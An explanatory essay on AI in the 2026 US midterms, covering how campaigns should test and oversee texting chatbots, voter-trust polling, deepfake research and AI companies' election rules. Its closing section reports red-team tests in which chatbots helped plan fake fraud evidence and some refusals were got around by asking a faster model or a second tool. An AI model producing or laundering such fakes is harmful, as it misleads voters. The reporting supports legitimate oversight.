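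Test questions should sound like texts from voters, with spelling mistakes and missing context. Some should have no answer in the approved material, and others should be attempts to provoke the chatbot. Testers should ask each important question several times, because the model may give two correct answers and then a fabricated one. Someone who didn't write the approved material should grade the answers, checking anything about voting against the election office's website.

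The campaign should repeat the test whenever it changes the documents or the vendor changes the model or its instructions. A vendor can update a model without the campaign noticing, so the contract should require advance notice.

### What the log has to contain

A transcript alone shows that an answer was wrong but often not why. For each reply, the log should record:

- the phone number, date and time
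- the voter's message and the exact reply
- the passages the software retrieved, with the version of each document
- the version of the model and the instructions
- what the filter did, and whether a person took over

Suppose the Hale campaign's chatbot gives someone the wrong date for a town hall. If the retrieved passage has the same wrong date, the campaign's document is wrong, and staff need to find everyone whose reply drew on it. If the passage has the right date, the model misstated it. If the software retrieved nothing relevant, the model probably made the date up, and the filter should have blocked the reply. Searching for the exact wrong sentence would miss many of the other people who got the wrong date, because the model words each answer differently.

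The log also helps staff check the campaign's summaries of conversations. IONCandidate, a rival to Convos, automatically tags the sentiment of messages and adds each exchange to an individual voter file, according to *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026). If the software tags a sarcastic "great job" as support, the voter may get a reminder to vote for a candidate they dislike. A reviewer who is already reading a conversation can check its tag in a few seconds.

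Detailed logs reduce the privacy of voters who mention their health or family. The campaign needs phone numbers to send corrections, but it can limit who sees them and delete the log soon after the last voting deadline. If a voter asks the campaign to delete a conversation earlier, staff should first check the chatbot's answers about voting, because they can't correct mistakes after the conversation is deleted.

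### How many conversations to read

A chatbot program might hold 21,000 conversations over 20 days, roughly the higher, unconfirmed count for Wisconsin. If one percent contained a false answer, 210 voters would get one. Reading every conversation at two minutes each would take 700 hours, so most campaigns would read a random sample.

If a share *p* of all conversations contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and a sample of 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A campaign that reads 300 conversations and finds no errors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At that rate, about 210 conversations could still contain errors. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or 21 conversations, staff would have to read about 3,000 without finding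 an error, which would take 100 hours.

This calculation assumes the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, the check can only show that the error rate is below about 2 percent. The sample also has to be random. Conversations that the software flags or voters complain about are worth reviewing too, but they can't show how often the chatbot errs in the rest.

Small programs need to check almost as many conversations as large ones. A campaign with 2,100 conversations would need to review nearly 300 and find no errors to conclude that its error rate is at most 1 percent, even though 1 percent would be only about 20 people.

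Spreading the 300 evenly over the program means reading 15 a day, which isn't enough to catch a sudden problem. If a software update pushed the error rate to 5 percent, a sample of 15 would have only a 54 percent chance of including an error on the first day. Reading 50 a day raises the chance to 92 percent and takes an hour and 40 minutes daily. A clean sample from before the update isn't reliable evidence, because it came from a version of the chatbot the campaign no longer uses.

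### A separate check for voting questions

An error-free sample of 300 conversations provides much less information about voting questions. If 5 percent of the program's conversations include one, that makes 1,050 conversations, but the sample will contain only about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 limits the error rate on voting questions only to about 18 percent, so as many as 190 voters could still have received wrong voting information.

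It makes more sense for staff to read all 1,050 of these conversations than to draw a separate sample of 300. At two minutes each, that takes 35 hours, or an hour and 45 minutes a day. Staff can then also find the particular people who need a correction, including those a sample would miss.

The conversations that most need checking are hard to find. If the campaign uses a fixed message for voting questions, the most dangerous answers will be in conversations that the filter didn't recognize as being about voting. The daily search should use different criteria from the filter and cover replies as well as questions. Any reply that the model wrote itself, rather than the fixed message, is worth checking if it contains a date, an address, a time or a word such as "ballot," "license" or "register." Many of these will be harmless replies about rallies, but they take only seconds to dismiss.

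### When to stop the chatbot

A campaign should decide before launch what will make it turn the chatbot off, because in October the manager will be reluctant to interrupt a program that seems to be working. A single made-up voting rule or seriously offensive reply is enough reason to turn it off. So is a logging failure, because any later errors would be impossible to trace.

Stopping the chatbot after every minor mistake would be impractical. At an error rate of 1 percent, a daily sample of 50 answers will contain at least one error on about two days in five. If staff instead stopped the chatbot only after finding three errors in a sample, that error rate would cause a false alarm about one day in 70. The same rule would stop the chatbot on nearly nine days in ten if the error rate were 10 percent. If a sample contains one or two errors about a candidate's record, staff can block that topic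 until they find the cause.

At least one person at the campaign and one at the vendor should be able to turn off the model at any hour. While it is off, the campaign should also stop sending opening texts, because they bring in more questions. Voters who write during the shutdown can get a fixed message with the election office's contact details. If someone will be available to answer them, the message can also say that a person will reply.

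### What human approval can mean

A person can approve every reply before it goes out, approve the material the chatbot draws on, or review conversations afterward. The table shows the estimated requirements of each option for 21,000 conversations, assuming three replies per conversation and 30 seconds to approve each reply.

| | Delay for the voter | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every reply | Minutes, or until morning at night | About 525 hours |
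| Approve the source material | None | About a day before launch, plus updates |
| Review afterward | None | About 70 hours, for 50 random conversations a day and all voting questions |

Having staff approve every reply is more feasible than the vendors' talk of scale suggests. It would take an average of 26 hours of work a day, enough for four people on full shifts. At $20 an hour, it would cost $10,500, compared with the unconfirmed $84,000 for the whole Wisconsin program. Replies would arrive in bursts after each round of texts, but the campaign could send the texts in smaller batches. Staff approval would also be close to the use that Peerly's Josh Justice accepts, in which AI guides volunteers. It wouldn't work for a chatbot with thousands of conversations a day, which CBS News reports these systems can handle. Tired staff might also approve replies without reading them, which would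 delay the replies without checking them.

Approving the source material is necessary and takes little work, but a person who approves a speech hasn't approved every sentence a model might write from it. A later review can check the actual answers, but voters will already have read them.

Whether these methods satisfy Carroll's principle depends on what it means for a campaign to own an answer. He warns of "confident errors that no human ever approved," which suggests that someone should approve each reply. But he asks only for approved sources, escalation and records that staff can review, and his product replies within 30 seconds. If owning an answer means having approved it, only the first method qualifies. If it means taking responsibility for the consequences, a campaign can combine approved sources with later review, as long as it reads enough replies to find mistakes and corrects them.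 Approved sources alone don't meet even this weaker standard, because the campaign wouldn't know what answers it was responsible for.

For voting questions, a campaign can meet the stricter standard with almost no extra work by having a person write the fixed message in advance, since that person has then approved every copy of it.

### Correcting a wrong answer

Mistakes are easier to correct by text than on a website, where the chatbot may not know who asked a question. Kennedy's campaign could remove its chatbot, but it probably couldn't reach everyone who had received the wrong link. A texting campaign has the phone numbers and can write to each person. For the Wisconsin voter with an expired license, a correction could read: "This is Dana from the Hale campaign. Yesterday our AI assistant told you that you can't vote with an expired license. That was wrong. Wisconsin accepts some expired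 IDs. Your clerk can confirm yours." The clerk's number would follow. One person should write the correction and another should check it, since Carroll warns that a rushed answer can do more damage than no answer, and a second mistake would leave the voter with no reason to believe either text.

Everyone who got the wrong answer should get the correction, including people who said they would vote for the opponent. A campaign would be tempted to skip those voters, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

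Some voters who received a wrong answer will have since opted out of texts, and ignoring an opt-out can be expensive under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The campaign should ask its lawyer in advance whether it may text these people a correction. If not, a volunteer may be able to call or visit them. Phone companies may also filter a sudden batch of texts, and some phones move messages from unknown senders out of the main inbox. Subtext's co-founder Mike Donoghue told Mitchell that people read 95 percent of texts within three minutes, but that is a vendor's figure. A campaign shouldn't assume a correction has arrived just because it sent one. It can ask voters to reply and call those who don't.

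How fast the campaign has to act depends on how much time the voter has left. A reasonable timetable, starting when anyone at the campaign or vendor learns of the error, would be:

| Time until the polls close | Wrong voting information | Wrong claim about a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | Same day | Within three days |
| 8 to 30 days | Within four hours | Within a day |
| 1 to 7 days | Within one hour | Same day |
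| Election Day | Within 15 minutes, by text and phone | Before the polls close |

A deadline that falls earlier than the one in the table takes precedence. If a voter asks on 1 October and the chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, and registration closes on 5 October, the voter has four days to register, not a month.

To correct errors quickly, staff also have to find them quickly. If they review conversations once each morning, an error could go unnoticed for almost a day. That is acceptable in September, but an answer sent at noon on Election Day wouldn't be reviewed until Wednesday, after voting had ended. In the last week, staff should check voting conversations every hour. On Election Day, the chatbot should send only fixed messages about voting, or a person should approve each reply. Even if 30 percent of that day's 1,050 conversations concerned voting, approving the replies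 would take about eight hours, which two people could share.

A correction made after the polls close may still help someone who voted by mail, though it is too late for someone who stayed home because of a wrong answer. In Arizona, a campaign whose chatbot gave the wrong deadline for fixing a mismatched signature could still help those voters get their ballots counted by correcting the error on the Wednesday or Thursday after the election, so it should keep someone working after the rest of the staff have left.

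## Judging the risk to voters' trust in elections

People who warned in 2026 that AI would damage "trust" could have meant belief in a particular message, trust in a candidate or in information generally, or confidence that officials count votes fairly. A voter who learns that a campaign's chatbot gave her the wrong deadline will probably stop believing the campaign's texts, but it is much less clear that she will start to doubt the vote count.

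Campaign AI can directly damage belief in a message and trust in the candidate who sent it. It can also damage trust in information generally, but less directly, since someone who has seen or heard about many convincing fakes may begin to doubt real recordings too. Its effect on trust in the vote count is even less direct. A fake video of Jon Ossoff talking about farms has nothing to do with ballots, so to doubt the count because of it, a viewer would have to reason that if campaigns invent speeches, officials may invent totals. An exception is when campaign AI gives a voter a wrong answer about voting, since the voter may blame election officials for it. Otherwise the obvious threat to confidence in the count is fabricated evidence of fraud, which campaigns usually don't make.

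### What voters told pollsters about AI

The Rainey Center, a policy organization, polled 1,010 likely voters on 15–18 May 2026. False or misleading content was the top concern about AI in politics for 62 percent. Fifty-seven percent said disclosure of AI-generated content was very important, and 78 percent said it was at least somewhat important. But in Katie Harbath's survey of campaign professionals the same month, only 12 percent of those who used AI in material for voters said they always disclosed it.

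A second May poll covered trust in the candidate. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 44.7 percent of 1,000 people would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for things like websites, ads and canvassing scripts. About half of those people said "much less likely." These are ordinary campaign materials, so the answers seem to reflect a dislike of AI in general as well as a fear of deception. Respondents were also predicting how they would react to a hypothetical candidate, and the penalty measured in the 2024 experiment on ad labels was small.

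The election didn't settle how large the penalty is. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes James Talarico, who won his Senate race in Texas, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. His win counts against the prediction that the fakes would defeat him, but Democrats did well across the country, and nobody knows what his margin would have been without the ads.

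Few voters trusted AI as a source, but many got information from it. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites an AAPC Foundation survey in which only 1 percent named AI as the source they believed most on elections. Yet about 20 percent planned to use it to research a race, and roughly twice as many had seen election information in an AI search summary. Another 2026 survey, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 60 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of independents were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. Undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach, were less likely to use a chatbot (9 percent) than people who had chosen the Democrats (15 percent) or the Republicans (17 percent).

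In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, two years before the midterms, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By March 2026 people were using AI more, but trust in it remained low, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These polls all measure what people think of AI, not how it has affected their trust in anything else. A voter can intensely dislike AI ads and still believe that her county will count her ballot.

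### Whether fakes make people doubt the truth

Experiments are better suited to that question, though the best-known ones are older than the current tools. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a short clip with no explanation, and others saw the full video, in which the comedian who voiced Obama reveals that it is fake. The short clips didn't fool significantly more people, but between 35 and 37 percent of those who saw one didn't know whether the insult was real, compared with about 28 percent of those who saw the full video.

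The people left unsure also had less trust in news on social media. This is the main experimental support for the idea that deepfakes wear down trust in information, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned the videos, not the uncertainty. People who were already suspicious of social media may have been more likely to answer "don't know." Losing some trust in news on social media may also not be a bad thing, and the study didn't ask about vote counts.

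Warnings can do similar harm. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warning people about deepfakes didn't help them tell fake political videos from real ones, but made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. This is a problem for everyone who gave voters general warnings about deepfakes in 2026, including election officials and reporters. A specific warning ("this image of ballot stuffing is fake") should do less damage because it gives people no reason to doubt anything else, though these experiments didn't compare the two kinds.

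Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who studies AI, described the same danger before the election in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). She said that constant vigilance is tiring and that people may end up assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. She also pointed out that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person. A single ad could therefore reduce a viewer's trust in both the candidate and real footage.

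Voters can only partly rely on chatbots to check election misinformation. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that they consistently pushed back on false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud. But most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who typed in a rumor would probably get a good answer, but might not after uploading a fake video of the same rumor.

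### Real evidence that politicians call fake

If voters know that anything can be fabricated, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph taken at a Detroit airport.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on politicians who falsely call true stories misinformation. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then saw an invented response from the politician. Calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologizing or keeping quiet. It worked mainly against written reports and was largely ineffective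 against video. The false denials didn't lower general trust in the media.

The result on video is reassuring only if people still trust video as much as they did when the researchers collected their data, before convincing AI video was cheap to make. Denials may work better now if that trust has fallen, but if it hasn't, an election office will have a hard time denying a fabricated video of fraud. I expect both problems to some degree, but no one seems to have repeated the experiments with voters who saw the 2026 ads, or counted how often candidates that year dismissed real recordings as AI.

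Campaigns can make such denials easier, and weaken their own attacks, by presenting genuine evidence in a fake video. The Talarico ad showed a fabricated Talarico reciting real posts, so his campaign could truthfully call the video a deepfake, and the posts got less attention than they might have.

### Fabricated evidence of fraud in Los Angeles

By the autumn, election officials worried less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence made to support whatever fraud theory was popular on election night, according to Gardner and Cleland. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people had already used AI to manipulate publicly available footage of ballot counting to make the count look fraudulent.

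Counties publish video of ballot counting so that suspicious voters can watch the count. The video also gives a forger a real room, workers and ballots to start from. A few altered seconds may be harder to spot than an invented scene, and viewers can confirm that the building and date are genuine. The county can point to the original, but that will convince only people who are willing to trust the county's copy.

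Some images were also entirely made up. One that PolitiFact rated false, shared on several platforms on 5 June, showed someone stuffing ballots into a California drop box.

The most successful fraud theory of that primary didn't depend on AI. Late on election night, an update of about 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayor's race appeared to contain none for Spencer Pratt. *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026) explains that a lag in the Associated Press's automated data caused some candidates' numbers to update shortly before his. The complete data gave Pratt 21,870 votes in an election-night update. The Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* reports that the theory took root "like no other" and that major conservative influencers and people close to Trump took it up.

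*How LA County registrar's office fights election misinformation* (Vargas, 2026) describes how the office answered false claims as they appeared, including a rumor that Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020, had voted, and used the experience to prepare for November. Smaller offices had less capacity for this work and less outside help than before. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the federal government had withdrawn training, free services and support for sharing information about threats. He added that many officials no longer trust the federal government enough to accept this help if it were offered now. A convincing fake does more harm where nobody has the time or standing to answer it, and that part of the risk has little to do with AI.

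### The warnings and what spread in November

In December 2025, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that people had seen only "the tip of the iceberg." The article also mentions an AI-generated image of fake Utah election results that someone posted before the polls closed. The Fulcrum's October article *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that experts had also expected fabricated evidence of fraud in 2024.

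That earlier forecast was mostly wrong. PolitiFact concluded that the expected surge of AI misinformation didn't happen in 2024 because text posts and out-of-context images were enough to mislead people. The failed forecast isn't strong evidence about 2026, when the tools were far better and campaigns used them much more. Still, the false claims that fact-checkers investigated around 3 November look similar to those from earlier elections.

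In Westchester County, New York, a programming error stopped machines from accepting paper ballots when the polls opened. The Associated Press article *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) describes posts that treated this as a Democratic plot to suppress Republican votes. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman on the ballot there, said there were no "shenanigans."

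The other claims also started from something real:

- A video supposedly showed that investigators had uncovered a huge voter registration fraud in Pennsylvania that month. It was a press conference from 2024, according to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026).
- In Nevada, 90,000 votes seemed to vanish from a House race. An Associated Press data-entry error had briefly added them, Lead Stories' *NO Evidence 90,000 Drop In Votes In Nevada District 2 House Race* (2026) reports. The man who posted about the drop admitted that he had no evidence of fraud.
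- A post shared almost 10,000 times announced that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent Democratic ballots in Houston. The FBI denied it. The photographs showed a vehicle from the Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco, and the account belonged to a self-described comedian.

The Houston case comes from CCTV News' *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a roundup of midterm rumors by China's state broadcaster. Chinese state media have a motive to make American elections look chaotic, but this report mostly relays debunkings by American journalists.

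These cases show that a person who wanted to allege fraud had plenty of material without AI, because in an election this large some machines fail and some people mistype numbers. The cases are not enough to conclude that AI didn't matter, since fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and that they can check, and an old video is easier to trace than a new fabrication. Some AI fakes may have circulated in private groups or passed as genuine. No one seems to have published a count of AI-made fraud evidence from November, or an estimate of how many voters saw it.

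### Confidence in the count before and after the vote

*Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked registered voters how confident they were that the midterm votes would be counted accurately. By October, the share of Democrats who were confident had fallen to 55 percent, from 75 percent in 2022. Republicans' confidence had risen slightly but was still lower.

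The Democrats in this poll had an explanation for the 20-point fall other than AI ads, which grew enormously over the same four years. The overwhelming majority called the president's attempts to influence elections a major problem, and one told the reporters he feared that Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. According to Political Wire's *Most Voters Believe the Midterm Elections Will Be Accurate* (2026), many voters in a New York Times/Siena poll also worried that Republicans could try to overturn the results, although a wide majority largely trusted that the results would be accurate. In ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026), about 60 percent of Americans were confident that the election would be fair and accurate.

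Pew's post-election survey, the largest published in November, covered 10,247 adults between 9 and 15 November, including 7,692 who reported voting. Of these voters, 83 percent thought the midterms were run well nationwide, and 94 percent thought they were run well in their own community (*Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide*, 2026). Van Green (2026) reports in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* that nearly all voters for Democratic candidates and 81 percent of voters for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately.

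Other polls found much less trust. *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (Parks, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Republicans considered the midterms "free and fair." Rasmussen Reports' *Most Republican Voters Suspect Cheating in Midterms* found that most Republicans suspected cheating had affected the elections, though a majority of all voters didn't think it had.

These results can be consistent because the questions differ. A Republican in a small town may know the people who count the ballots there and still distrust the count in a city in another state. "Free and fair" also covers matters other than counting, such as who was allowed to vote. Pew found a sharp party split over the nationwide count of mail ballots, which have been the subject of fraud claims since well before AI video existed.

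Much of the rest is probably because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and supporters of the winning side usually express more confidence in an election than supporters of the losing side. That may also be why States United Democracy Center's *After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections* found confidence higher than at any point since the 2024 presidential cycle. The election also had record spending on AI ads, but these polls can't show whether the ads raised or lowered confidence, because a change in who won can move the figures by far more than AI plausibly could. None of the polls would detect it if fabricated evidence lowered confidence by two points among the people who saw it.

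The effect of AI on voters' confidence in the count is unknown. No post-election survey seems to have asked voters whether AI affected their confidence in the result, or compared people who saw fabricated evidence with people who didn't. An experiment could show one group an altered clip of ballot counting, a second group the original, and a third group the altered clip with the county's correction. Researchers would ask all three groups that day, and again a month later, how much they trust the count.

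### What a campaign's own rules can reach

Going by what is known about who made it, guardrails on campaigns would not have stopped the altered footage in Los Angeles, and they certainly wouldn't have stopped a comedian's post or a data lag at a news agency. Fraud claims are often made and spread by anonymous accounts and influencers with no AI policy to follow. A candidate who intends to dispute a loss dishonestly won't be restrained by a rule they can cancel.

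A campaign's conduct can still affect trust in the count in a few ways, most directly through texting. CCTV News describes a Texas post from 4 November whose author had received a voting reminder addressed to someone with his grandfather's name. His grandfather had died in 2010, so he took the text as proof that a dead man was registered. In fact, a third-party service had meant to remind a living voter in his forties with the same name, but the text went to the wrong phone. Campaigns send millions of texts from voter files full of old numbers, so they will accidentally produce more false evidence of this kind. It would help if texts named their sender and let people report a wrong number with a simple reply, and if campaigns removed old numbers from their lists.

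Some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported false texts about changes to polling places. The county hadn't sent them, and the Associated Press reports that election watchdogs didn't know who had or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. Campaigns can't prevent such texts, but they can avoid making them more believable. If legitimate campaigns never announce polling places by text and always refer voters to the election office, a text that names a new location will stand out.

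A campaign's chatbot also needs a rule for questions about fraud, especially after the polls close. Consumer chatbots did well on these questions in the Brennan Center's tests, but a campaign's instructions can change how a model answers. If a voter asks Hale's chatbot whether the county threw out ballots, it should send a fixed message with a link to the county's account. The campaign therefore has to keep someone on duty until the result is final, or switch the chatbot off on election night.

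Campaigns could adopt two more rules with almost no effort. The first is not to make AI images of ballots, drop boxes or counting rooms, even as a labeled joke, because anyone can crop out the label and post the picture as evidence. The second is to check with the election office before sharing a fraud claim, and with people who were in the room before dismissing a recording as AI. Checking the recording also protects the campaign, since the original recording may turn up a day later.

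## Making the rules binding on campaigns

A campaign that writes its own AI rules can also drop them, and it is most tempted to do so in the last week of October, when the race is close and the staff are tired.

### The weakness of self-regulation

A campaign that limits itself takes on a cost that its rivals can avoid. In a chatbot program the size of Wisconsin's, reading a sample of conversations plus every one about voting would take about 70 hours, or $1,400 at $20 an hour. A rival that skipped these checks could spend that money on texts to another 20,000 voters, at the unconfirmed Wisconsin price of about 7 cents each. Both campaigns might be willing to check if each knew the other would, but neither can see the other's logs to confirm it.

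Some rules are harder than others for a campaign to adopt without its rivals. Sending voters to the election office's website takes almost no effort and gives a rival no advantage, so a campaign can easily adopt that rule alone. Rules that require a prominent label on attack ads or forbid inventing an opponent's words most need an outside enforcer, because a campaign that follows them gives up something it thinks will win votes.

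Most campaigns also shut down after Election Day, letting their staff go and paying their last bills. A fine imposed the following spring may fall on a campaign with no money, and a losing candidate may never run again. Consultants, vendors, parties and AI companies will still want business in the next election, so the threat of punishment should deter them more.

In his July column, Carroll relies on voters instead. He argues that they notice when a campaign uses AI carelessly, which gives campaigns a reason to be careful. This is true of visible mistakes. For example, Scott Wiener's campaign in San Francisco shut down its parody chatbot within days of the first complaints. But Carroll also warns that wrong answers are hard to detect, and voters can't punish an error they don't recognize. The experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest that people are poor at noticing false claims.

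Suppose a campaign's chatbot will give some voters the wrong polling place unless the campaign spends $1,400 on checks, and the error has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming public. A campaign that cares only about its own interests should pay for the checks only if the publicity would do it more than $70,000 of damage (1,400 ÷ 0.02). The 1 in 50 figure is a guess, but no report of such an error by a texting chatbot surfaced in 2026, so campaigns have little reason to think the chance is higher.

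### The consultants' association

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) is the closest thing political consulting has to a professional body. Its code of ethics bars members from making false or misleading attacks on opponents, and in May 2023 its board unanimously condemned deceptive deepfakes as a violation of the code. The code applies in every state and, unlike most state laws, all year.

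No public AAPC sanction of a consultant over a deepfake has come to light, although there were many ads in the 2026 cycle that the association could have reviewed. It may have handled complaints privately, and some of the people who made the ads may not be members. Unlike lawyers, political consultants don't need a license to work, so one who loses AAPC membership can keep working for any campaign that will hire them. Expulsion would matter more if party committees refused to hire firms the association had expelled. The association would then have to publish its decisions, but part of its income comes from the dues of the people it would be punishing.

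The code would do little in any case about a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling place. The code mainly prohibits deception, and a firm whose chatbot makes this mistake usually didn't mean to deceive anyone.

### What a vendor's contract can require

A vendor can do more than a trade association, because it holds every conversation and controls what the chatbot does. Besides the terms on data and software changes that any AI contract needs, a campaign can require the vendor to:

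- send a message that the campaign has approved whenever a voter asks about voting
- keep searchable logs and hand them over on request
- let someone outside the company test the chatbot
- turn off the model within 15 minutes of a call from the campaign
- report any wrong answer about voting within an hour of finding it
- give up part of its fee if it breaks these terms

The last item matters most once the campaign has closed. A campaign could hold back a fifth of the fee until the final voting deadline has passed and the vendor has delivered the logs. Withholding payment is much easier than suing, since a committee with no staff is unlikely to hire a lawyer in January to recover a few thousand dollars.

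A contract between a campaign and its vendor binds only those two parties, and both may prefer to keep quiet about a mistake. A voter who got the wrong voting date generally can't enforce the contract. Contracts therefore help a careful campaign protect itself from its vendor's mistakes, but they do little about a campaign that doesn't care about mistakes.

Political parties could close part of that gap. They control much of the access to the voter file, and the Texas Democratic Party already attaches conditions to it. A party could require any campaign that uses its data for AI texting to follow the terms above, and could still cut off violators after the election. Getting agreement within a party may be difficult, since the Democratic National Committee couldn't get its sister committees to sign much softer guidelines in 2024. The terms also wouldn't bind outside groups that buy their data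 elsewhere, and the best-known chatbot program of 2026, in Wisconsin, came from an outside group.

### What the AI companies allow

Many campaign chatbots probably run on another company's language model, and that company can cut off customers who break its rules. The three best-known model companies had quite different rules for campaigns in 2026.

OpenAI has the strictest rules on campaign use. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the company's ban on "scaled campaign messaging," which covers images and video as well as text. A chatbot that texts thousands of voters in support of a candidate seems to fall within the ban, so a vendor that built one on OpenAI's models would risk losing its account. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president.

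Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, points out that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election statement suggests that some uses are allowed. OpenAI tries to reconcile the two by defining campaigning as scaled messaging that advocates for or against a side, but what counts as "scaled" is still unclear.

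Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its former blanket ban covered even requests for votes or contributions (Anthropic, 2024). By April 2026, the company treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists what the company still forbids, including deceptive campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about how to vote. Its usage policy also forbids mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. A vendor whose chatbot runs on Claude must therefore be open about the chatbot being AI, which is the requirement Carroll left out of his list.

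Anthropic tested two of its models on 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that acted out the steps of a covert influence operation, the figures were 94 and 90 percent. These are good results, but they measure whether a model refuses bad requests. This kind of test wouldn't catch a campaign chatbot that invents a registration deadline, because the campaign has made no bad request.

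Anthropic's main protection against wrong voting information is a banner that sends people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current registration and polling information. The banner appears on Anthropic's own website, Claude.ai, so a voter texting with a campaign's chatbot would not see it, even if the chatbot ran on Claude.

Google says less about campaigns. According to Bernard, its elections page covers deception in search results and ads, misinformation on YouTube, and a tool that helps politicians find AI copies of their faces. The page doesn't discuss what Google's own chatbot and image and video generators are allowed to create. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in the media these tools produce, which helps identify a fake after someone has made it.

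Other companies' rules vary even more. Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, Meta's election statement doesn't mention safeguards for its chatbot, and xAI, which makes Grok, has no clear election policy. A vendor that one company turns away can go to another, or download a model such as Meta's Llama and run it on its own computers. Meta's terms prohibit using Llama for disinformation, but the company can't see conversations on those computers.

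### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether AI products would help with election disinformation. Its researchers took false claims from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results and presented them to six chatbots. All six rejected the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

The details were less reliable. Larry Norden, who worked on the study, told Hendrix that half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Ahmed gives the example of Claude, which correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing one worker but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that no model in their test affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedging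 answers to 22 percent of them.

The researchers had much more success when they asked for fake evidence. All the chatbots helped them think through how to make it convincing, but most then refused to write 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator. Grok wrote all 100, explaining that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. In a later run, Grok again wrote the prompts, but without that explanation.

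Every image, video or audio tool in the study produced some convincing fakes. Ahmed describes a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a fake government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters.

Some of the refusals were easy to get around. ChatGPT's slower version, which works through a request before answering, wouldn't make a fake Homeland Security memo without marking it as fictional, but the faster version removed the mark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, made a picture of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked.

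In October the center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. This was evidently OpenAI, since Ahmed writes that ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. The faster version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused the request. Gemini and Meta AI had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

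Since 2 August, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots weren't checking for those labels. Norden told Hendrix in August that Gemini was the exception and had improved by reading them. The law doesn't require a common format, so one company's tool can't necessarily read another's labels.

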